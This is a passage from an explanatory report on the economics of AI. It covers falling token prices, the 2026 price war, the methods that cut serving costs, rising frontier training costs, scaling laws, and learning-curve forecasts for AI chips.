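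Zhang and colleagues built a similar index using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Their index fell by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because many of them switched to more capable models instead of saving all the money.

| Study | Period | Price measured | Yearly fall |
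|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Late 2021 to early 2025 | Cheapest token price at a given score | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | Lowest cost of reaching a given score | 13-fold (92%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running a test, among the best bargains | 5-fold to 10-fold (80% to 90%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | Token price for a given quality, weighted by use | 3.4-fold (71%) |
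| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Token price for a given capability, all listings equal | 1.7-fold (40%) |

Much of the gap between the last two rows probably comes from which models the indexes cover and how they weight them. Zhu weights every listing equally, even those that hardly anyone uses. For 56 models with known OpenRouter usage in 2025, he found that the quality-adjusted price fell by 86% a year unweighted and by 95% a year weighted by use. The sample is small, but it suggests that prices fell fastest among the most heavily used models.

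The dates matter too. Zhang and colleagues include 2024 and the price cuts of late summer 2026, while Zhu's main estimate covers neither.

The two indexes also define quality differently. Zhang and colleagues count a model's speed and how much text it can take in at once as part of its quality, so improvements in either make their index fall faster. Zhu adjusts only for capability. The way his main method allows for errors in the capability scores probably understates the fall. Treating the scores as exact would raise his estimate from 40% to 59% a year.

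However, six of the benchmarks that Zhu used to link older and newer models showed signs that some models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models but lowered the estimated fall in price to about 30% a year. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and benchmarks measure that much less reliably than they rank models.

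The studies of test scores are most relevant to buyers who need a fixed ability and will switch to whichever model provides it most cheaply. The indexes that show slower declines more closely reflect price changes across the whole market, though neither includes private discounts.

### How a token becomes cheaper to produce

Developers can train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. The small model needs much less computation for each token. In November 2021 GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), cost $60 per million tokens and scored 44% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. By September 2024 a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, which Meta had trained partly to imitate larger models, scored 64% and cost 8 cents per million tokens. The price had fallen 750-fold, and the model was 58 times smaller. If cost is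 proportional to size, the reduction in size explains most of the fall, and other changes, including better hardware and lower margins, explain the remaining factor of about 13. Small models improved partly because of distillation and partly because of better training data.

Distillation may help explain why prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a new level, since a smaller model can copy an ability only once a larger model has it. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of achieving GPQA Diamond scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the cost for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, which could be true as well. A distilled model may match its teacher on a benchmark but do worse on unusual tasks. If so, the price of general ability has fallen less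 than these studies imply.

Another method is to use only part of a model for each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them each time. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion per token needs about a tenth as much calculation as one that uses all of them, but it still needs enough memory to hold all 100 billion. Among open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts designs were often the best value at higher scores, while ordinary models were cheapest at the lowest scores. They warn that the mixture-of-experts models were also newer, so other improvements could explain part of their advantage.

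Serving many customers at once, or batching, saves money because a GPU spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory. Suppose an ordinary model has 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 100 gigabytes, and a GPU can read 8 terabytes a second. The GPU must read all the weights to produce each token, so a single customer gets at most 80 tokens a second. If the GPU costs $1.70 an hour, as estimated above, a million tokens cost about $5.90. If 50 customers share the GPU, it reads the weights once for all of them, and the cost falls to about 12 cents. The real saving is smaller because the GPU must also read stored data for each customer's conversation. Larger batches can also make everyone wait longer.

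Lowering the precision of the weights from 8 bits to 4 would halve the data to read and so halve the cost again, to about 6 cents, if reading the weights still limits the speed. Batching and mixture-of-experts designs partly offset each other's savings, because 50 customers' tokens together need most of the experts. The GPU then has to read nearly the whole model and saves mainly on calculation. Providers therefore need very large batches to get the full benefit of such models.

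Caching avoids repeating work. An AI agent carrying out a long task resends its earlier steps to the model with each new one. The provider can store the results of processing that text and charge about a tenth of the normal price for it, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If 90% of a customer's tokens are cached at that price, the average price per token is 81% lower than without caching, even though the list price hasn't changed. The bill may still be large, because agents send so many tokens.

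Gundlach and colleagues' threefold yearly gain combines all of these methods without showing how much each contributes. Several also have limits. Precision cannot go much lower, and once a provider has filled its batches, it cannot make the same saving again. It is harder to say how small a model can become before it loses a given ability.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer GPUs in 2026

Token prices fell sharply during 2026. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a usage-weighted index from the data company Silicon Data dropped 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. Another index, from the spending-management company Ramp, tracks what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic and was down 48% from its late-February peak. Cheaper hardware cannot explain the fall, because GPU rents rose over the year (Phillips, *AI prices are soaring and crashing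 at the same time*, 2026).

Neither token index adjusts for quality, and part of their decline came from customers choosing cheaper models. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that frontier models' share of use in Ramp's data fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Chris Clark of OpenRouter says agents have also increased the share of cheap cached tokens. Steve Hou of Silicon Data points to a switch to open-weight models, but that switch cannot explain the fall in Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models.

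Developers also cut their prices. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. Between the start of August and early September, the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and by 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents.

How much of this is lower cost and how much is lower margin? The price of a token can be written as

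(GPU rent per hour / tokens per GPU-hour) × markup

where the markup is the ratio of the price to the cost of the GPU time. Suppose rents rose by 20% while the price fell by 48%, as in Ramp's index. The number of tokens per GPU-hour would have to rise 2.3-fold to keep the markup the same. At the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, that would take about nine months, and the fall in Ramp's index took about eight. Better methods could therefore account for most of it, if they kept improving at the same pace and customers took the gain as cheaper tokens rather than more capable models.

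Silicon Data's index fell 54% in only five months. On the same assumptions, better methods alone would have taken more than ten months to produce that fall, so lower margins or a shift to cheaper models and cached tokens probably contributed a lot.

The cut to Luna's price is clearer evidence about margins, because the cost of running an existing model is unlikely to fall by 80% overnight. Either OpenAI had been earning a large margin on Luna, perhaps because its costs had fallen earlier without a price cut, or it started selling the model near or below cost. Phillips describes a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic for market share. Solar manufacturers also sold at or below cost, but they had idle factories, whereas AI companies cut prices when computing power was becoming more expensive.

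GPU rents can rise even if GPUs cost no more to make or run, because owners of scarce GPUs can charge more for the same machine, as polysilicon producers did for their silicon. Some of the profit then moves from the companies that sell tokens to the companies that own GPUs. A developer with its own GPUs pays no rent, but gives up what it could earn by renting them out.

Phillips argues that AI companies increasingly charge less than their services cost to provide. The two price trends alone cannot establish this, because they leave out how many tokens a GPU produces in an hour. The companies' total spending cannot establish it either. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that total does not show how much was spent on answering customers' requests.

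### Do lower prices lead to higher spending?

Optimists about AI companies' revenue often cite the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it, because coal power would become cheaper and so more widely used. Token use has certainly grown. OpenRouter's customers went from using 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion a week by October 2026, though the marketplace also gained many customers over that time.

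Spending on AI does not always rise with use. In August and September 2026, businesses on Ramp's platform used more tokens but spent about the same in total. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, said this had not happened before. The top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Two months of data from one company's customers are not enough to establish a trend, especially during a price war.

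Using more tokens does not always require more computing power. If the price per token halves and customers spend the same amount, they use twice as many tokens. But if each GPU-hour also produces 2.3 times as many tokens as before, serving those customers takes about 13% fewer GPU-hours.

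## Why does training the most capable models cost more each year?

Training, the work of producing a model before anyone can use it, gets cheaper every year for a fixed level of ability. The AI company Magic reported in September 2026 that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a large open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run). The run cost about $0.5 million, according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). But training the best model of the day gets more expensive. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train in 2023, and its successors have probably cost far more.

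### Estimating the cost of a run

The GPT-4 figure comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. A developer can use its chips again after a run, so they counted only the value that the chips lose while the run lasts:

V × (H / 8,760) × 0.32

V is the value of one chip at the start of the run, including its share of the servers and network. H is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value as better ones appear. If 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each run for 90 days, the hardware cost is about $24 million, although buying the chips would cost $300 million. The researchers then added the cost of electricity. They estimate that the hardware that trained GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the run.

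They applied this method to 41 models that each ranked in the top ten for training compute when released. The cost of a run rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead gave costs about twice as high but nearly the same growth, 2.5-fold a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices the researchers had to estimate, raised the growth to about threefold a year.

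Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. The compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable ones at a given time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Since chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, the cost should grow by

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4

This nearly matches the 3.5-fold estimate, although the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. Developers use more chips at once and run them for longer, which adds far more to the cost than better chips save. The total cost therefore rises even though each calculation gets cheaper, much as chip factories became more expensive while transistors became cheaper.

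### Has a run cost a billion dollars yet?

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4 and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected a training run to cost nearly that much as early as 2024. Developers rarely publish the cost of a run, so the best check on these forecasts is their total spending on computing.

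Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about fourfold growth a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Higher prices account for some of the increase, since the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

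These totals include the cost of running models for customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to figures that Epoch AI took from press reports. If research and training still made up 60% of the total, Anthropic would now be spending about $24 billion a year on them. A run that costs $1 billion by Cottier and colleagues' method would cost about $2 billion at rental prices, less than a tenth of that budget.

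So the leading developers can easily afford the training run in the forecast. The forecast may even be too low. If training costs had risen 3.5-fold a year since GPT-4, they would have passed $1 billion in late 2025 and reach nearly $5 billion by the start of 2027. But company budgets cannot show what any particular run cost.

### Experiments, staff and data

Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments, failed attempts and evaluations. Based on evidence from a few older models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model, including the final run, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone. They also estimated the pay of researchers and engineers for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. With company shares counted as pay, staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, computing hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. These estimates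 exclude the cost of training data.

Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, which leaves roughly $2.9 billion for staff, data and everything else apart from compute.

AI may itself be making experiments a larger expense. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

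If AI tools let researchers do four times as much work but compute stays the same, progress speeds up only 2.1-fold, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. If compute also quadruples, progress speeds up fourfold. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to buy more compute for them. These figures rest on assumptions about how much progress depends on researchers' work and on compute, but the incentive exists whenever researchers need compute to test their ideas.

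### How much less compute does the same ability need?

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, and they disagree widely about how fast it improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compiles four estimates.

Two studies compare models from different years. Anson Ho and colleagues looked at 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found a halving time of nine months for models that classify images. The margins of error are wide. Ho and colleagues' 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means a yearly improvement of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold. One likely reason is that newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, so the effects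 of the two are hard to separate, like those of experience and time in a learning curve.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the scale of frontier models. The innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year, that was independent of scale.

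A new method can reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in large runs if it makes better use of additional compute. Suppose a new design uses compute C, and the old design would need k · C^1.2 to match it, where k is a constant. The old design then needs k · C^0.2 times as much compute as the new one, and this factor is ten times larger for a run with 100,000 times as much compute. A developer training small models would see little benefit. Because the gain depends on scale, some of the measured progress in efficiency happened only because developers spent more on compute.

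The fourth estimate is the one from the previous section, for using models. Tadepalli gives it half the weight because he is interested in the cost of running AI researchers, and gives each of the other three a sixth.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed performance, language models | 2.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for a fixed performance, image classifiers | 2.5-fold |
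| Gundlach and colleagues, training | Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, use | Compute to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond | 3.2-fold |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | All four | 2.5-fold |

(The yearly gains are derived from the rates and halving times that Tadepalli gives.)

Averaging only the three training estimates in the same way gives about twofold a year. That is probably a better figure for the cost of training, though it still combines estimates for language models and image classifiers.

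The disagreement leads to very different cost estimates after a few years. GPT-4 cost $40 million to train. If chips improve by 49% a year, training an equally good model by the start of 2027 would cost about $0.2 million at Ho and colleagues' rate, but about $6 million if developers got only the gains that do not depend on scale.

A trend based on published models may also be inaccurate because it misses the best methods that companies keep private. Magic's fiftyfold advantage over DeepSeek's model equals nearly four years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, even though both companies were working in 2026.

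### Why more compute keeps paying off

Developers buy more compute because they can roughly predict its effect. They train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers, for example in mathematics or programming. Developers usually measure pretraining by its loss, the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

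Researchers have found that loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute grows. This is called a scaling law, and a simple version is

L = E + a · C^(-α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The constants a and α come from fitting the curve to data. The second term has the same form as Wright's law, with compute in place of cumulative output. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts that term by 11%, so each further cut of that size costs many times more than the last. Halving the term takes about a million times as much compute.

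A developer can train small models, fit a curve to their results, and estimate how good a much larger model will be before paying for it, which makes a billion-dollar run easier to justify. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on internal code it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the models gave to the right token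 rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% in the second.

The scaling law predicts the opposite. If compute grows by a constant percentage each year, the reducible part of the loss also falls by a constant percentage, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. To make loss fall seven times as fast with the same α, a developer whose compute had been growing threefold a year would need to increase it about 2,000-fold a year, so extra spending alone cannot plausibly explain the change.

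One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. The trend did change with the model that Brockman described as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the average rate since 2022, about twice the earlier rate, is a better guide to the future than the rate in the latest months. Better training methods could also have changed the scaling law itself. The loss figures alone are not enough to tell, because they do not include how much compute each model used.

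Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the same data as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, which seems right under either explanation. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of the second stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore spend more on training and get a better model without any change in pretraining loss.

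### How quickly a model loses its market

Competition gives developers another reason to keep spending on new models. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 frontier models on the OpenRouter marketplace, starting four weeks after each model's release. The typical model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks and fell to about 4% of its starting level after a year, even though the model had not got worse. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounted for almost none of it. Developers typically stopped offering a model after 16 months.

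On average, a frontier model's market share fell by about 7% a week. If the market stayed the same size, a model would earn only about 14 weeks' worth of its initial revenue over its lifetime. A developer that stopped training new models would soon have few sales.

So far, market growth has partly offset this. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. If OpenRouter had grown only as fast as the leading AI companies, that model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, and large companies that have built a model into their own systems probably switch more slowly.

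How fast a frontier model's share declines also depends on the task. The share halved in nine weeks for programming and in seven months for role-play. It did not decline for translation, perhaps because older models already translate well enough for most customers.

Some of the money spent on a model keeps its value longer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ability a developer carries over to its next models loses about 40% to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for the model itself. AI developers seem to keep more from one generation to the next than memory-chip makers, whose experience with one type of chip hardly helped with the next.

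### What could end the rise

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) named investment as a key potential bottleneck, but it does not seem to be the most urgent one now. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth in compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's tripled in a year to more than $40 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Such plans depend on continued revenue growth, which a long price war could disrupt.

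The supply of chips may be a firmer limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the world total kept tripling, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. To keep growing fourfold, they would then need the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

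If growth in total compute slows, a developer could still put a larger share of its compute into training, leaving less for its customers. The cost of the largest training run could therefore keep rising for a limited time.

Customers could also stop paying for better models. If older models became good enough for programming, as they may already be for translation, the best new model would earn less and an expensive training run would be harder to justify. Programming makes up half of the use that OpenRouter classifies by task, and customers who use models for programming still switch quickly to better ones.

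Progress might instead depend less on extra hardware over time. In an October paper, Tadepalli simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress with a fixed stock of chips. They did so in 49% of his simulations, though he says this figure is not a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. His model covers only the compute that runs these systems, not the compute for training runs and experiments, so it cannot show whether training would stop getting more expensive.

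Developers could also agree to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that they set common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they can better understand and monitor their models. This might not stop costs from rising. As Lorica notes in discussing Anthropic's response, a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

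## How far can learning curves forecast AI costs?

Most records of AI costs cover only a few years, and forecasters have to decide how far to extrapolate from them. Researchers have tested such extrapolation on dozens of older technologies.

### Forecasts from past data only

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. At each point in a record, they calculated the average yearly change using only the six most recent years of costs, then extended it up to 20 years ahead. Comparing these forecasts with the actual costs gave them 6,391 forecast errors.

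They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with a trend:

y(t) = y(t-1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with a typical size of K. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a shock shifts all later costs and errors build up. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is about

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes in the forecaster's data. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five yearly changes, the bracket is 1.2 for next year's cost and 100 for the cost in 20 years, so the typical error grows about ninefold. If K is 0.1, a typical 20-year forecast is wrong by a factor of 2.7.

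Forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One likely reason is that a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, fitted to the same errors, their model matched the spread of the errors well. Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, which suggests that rates of improvement are fairly stable.

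Their formula, applied to solar module data up to 2013, gives a central price for 2025 of about $0.25 per watt and a 95% interval from $0.05 to $1.27, in 2013 dollars. The actual price at the end of 2025 was about $0.07 in those dollars, near the bottom of an interval wide enough to include most plausible prices.

The test also makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies were improving. They dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, but a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude them. The remaining sample is also weighted toward chemicals and metals, with 39 of them and only four kinds of computer hardware.

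### Wright's law against Moore's law

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues ran the same test on 51 of these technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), using Wright's law, which links cost to cumulative output. They based the forecasts on actual future output, which gave Wright's law a large advantage, but it still did only slightly better than Moore's law, which predicts cost from the date alone. Cumulative output usually grows so smoothly that it predicts cost much as the date does.

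In practice, a forecaster using Wright's law must also predict output, which is difficult. Many analysts use S-shaped curves to do this, but *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard way of fitting them. Moore's law is therefore the simpler choice if growth continues as before, while Wright's law is more useful for asking what happens if growth changes, provided that experience actually lowers costs.

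The fitted learning rates need careful interpretation. Milk has a rate of 83% in these data because the industry improved by 2% a year while its cumulative output grew by less than 1% a year. The rate for DRAM is 38%, nearly twice what Irwin and Klenow found within single types of memory chip, because it covers several generations of chips.

### The record of expert forecasts

Experts did much worse than simple extrapolation at forecasting the cost of solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar system costs from nine teams that model the energy economy. On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had them falling by as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 under the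 average projection, but it actually cost about $20.

Many of these models assume a minimum cost below which solar power can never fall, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. The modellers call their results projections rather than forecasts, but the results still inform climate policy. A forecast that other researchers made in 2010 with Wright's law was far more accurate. Even optimists overestimated costs. Naam (2020) found in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* that solar power cost less than half what he had forecast in 2011, and less than a quarter of what the International Energy Agency had forecast in 2010.

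The experts erred in the other direction on American nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite a study which found that cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Extrapolating the recent trend would probably have corrected both errors, at least once nuclear costs had begun to rise.

### Which parts of AI resemble which technologies?

**Chips** are the part of AI most like solar modules. Factories make them by the million, customers buy the same few models, and companies pay for each complex design only once. In Lafond and colleagues' data, transistors had a learning rate of 44%. Learning curves are a reasonable way to forecast chip costs, although they cannot predict Nvidia's profit margin.

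**Data centres** are closer to wind farms, because each site needs its own permits and cables, but they are also being built in larger units. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems had risen 1.9-fold a year. If the trends it found continued, the largest system in June 2030 would cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. Larger sites may save money, as larger wind turbines did, but builders have no experience with sites of record size, and similar inexperience made coal plants more expensive when they grew too quickly.

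Whether **power** gets cheaper with scale depends on where a company gets it. Solar panels and batteries are small and standardized, whereas a gas plant or a grid connection has to be engineered for its site. Combined-cycle gas plants had a learning rate of only about 1%. Electricity makes up 7% of the cost of a GPU-hour, so the supply of power matters more than its price. Leading AI supercomputers improved their performance per watt 1.34-fold a year, but their power needs doubled annually.

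**Algorithms** don't fit the comparison with manufactured goods such as solar panels. A solar factory has to repeat its work for every panel, but a better training method needs to be found only once, and anyone who has the code can copy it for almost nothing. Algorithms therefore have no natural unit of production to plot on the horizontal axis of a learning curve. A forecaster could count experiments, researchers or compute, but each would give a different learning rate. McNerney and colleagues' model of design complexity may fit best, since it counts attempts at improvement, but AI companies don't publish how many they make.

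The cost axis has problems too. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that AI does not follow one settled efficiency law, and cites two very different rates. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months until 2019, which is a 1.7-fold drop each year. The price of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or nearly 17-fold a year, though this also includes cheaper hardware and lower margins. A forecaster can extend a trend in algorithmic efficiency over time for one fixed task, but should not expect it to hold for other tasks.

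The cost of **fitting models into organizations** probably resembles the soft costs of solar power, because each employer has its own data, software and rules. Lessons from a bank may be of little use to a supplier working in a hospital. The closest cost record is for IT projects. A minority of them went far over budget, but overruns are weak evidence of how costs change from one project to the next. AI might also do much of the adaptation itself, as robots have begun to do in mounting solar modules.

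### A worked forecast for AI chips

The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips grew about 1.49-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. The computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimates. If output keeps growing at a steady rate, cumulative output grows at the same rate, so the exponent in Wright's law is

b = ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44

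The learning rate is 1 - 2^(-0.44), or about 26%. Wright's law and Moore's law then give the same forecast, a gain of 49% a year, as long as output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

Suppose output growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year. Moore's law would still predict that the computing a dollar buys grows 49% a year, but Wright's law would predict about 19% (a factor of 1.5^0.44). After five years, a dollar would buy 7.3 times as much computing under Moore's law and 2.4 times as much under Wright's.

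Growth in cumulative output would slow gradually, not immediately as that calculation assumes. In the first year after the slowdown, cumulative output would still grow by 90%, and performance per dollar would improve by 32%. By the fifth year, the annual improvement would fall to 21%. The total gain over the five years would be threefold rather than 2.4-fold.

Both versions assume that experience causes the whole improvement. If it causes only half, as the wartime production data suggest, the yearly gain would eventually settle at about 33%.

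The two growth rates also come from different periods. The 2.5-fold figure leaves out 2023, when additions to computing capacity grew about sixfold. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total available capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That estimate is closer to a cumulative measure and covers nearly the same years as the price data. Using it lowers the learning rate to 21%. Adding up the quarterly sales behind the 49% estimate gives about 20%. The table also shows results for both ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

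| | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in performance per dollar, 2023–25 | 36% | 49% | 66% |
| Learning rate, if output grows 2.5-fold a year | 21% | 26% | 32% |
| Yearly gain if that growth slows to 1.5-fold | 15% | 19% | 25% |
| Learning rate, if cumulative output grows 3.3-fold a year | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Yearly gain if that growth slows to 1.5-fold | 11% | 15% | 19% |

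A longer record gives a similar result. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a 41% yearly gain for Nvidia's GPUs, although their data start long before 2019. Combining the two figures gives a learning rate of 25%.

The interval in the table reflects only uncertainty about the past trend, and future shocks would widen it. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, and their fitted line implies a K of about 0.32 for AI chips. With three years of data, the typical error of a five-year forecast is then a factor of about three in either direction. Under Moore's law, a dollar would buy 7.3 times as much computing after five years, but anything from 2.3 to 24 times would be unsurprising. With 18 years of data, the typical error would still be more than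 a factor of two.

### The trouble with measuring output in compute

This forecast is somewhat circular because better chips move both axes of the learning curve. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures output in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two units. If Nvidia launches a chip that is twice as fast at the same price, the cost per unit halves and output doubles, even though the factory makes no more chips.

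If spending grows by a factor s each year and performance per dollar by a factor p, output grows by s · p, and the exponent is

b = ln p / (ln s + ln p)

If spending were constant, s and b would both be 1, and the learning rate would be 50% for any steady rate of improvement, even if chipmakers learned nothing from production. In practice, the big cloud companies' capital spending has grown about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, and 1.7 × 1.49 is indeed about 2.5.

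Measuring output in other units changes the learning rate. It is 41% if output is measured in dollars, and about 50% if it is measured in chips, assuming their average price has risen by 15% a year, as Nvidia's launch prices have. The rate also depends on how performance is defined. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, which also takes account of memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

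A forecaster can avoid some of this confusion by starting from spending. If spending growth fell from 70% to 20% a year, Wright's law would eventually predict that performance per dollar grows about 15% a year, whether output is measured in dollars or in compute. This prediction still assumes that experience causes the improvement.

Spending growth will probably slow. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Five more years of 70% growth would multiply it by 14. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five large technology companies was on track to overtake the cash from their operations that year.

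### Will AI research make costs fall faster?

AI that does research could break these trends. A speed-up would have a precedent. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

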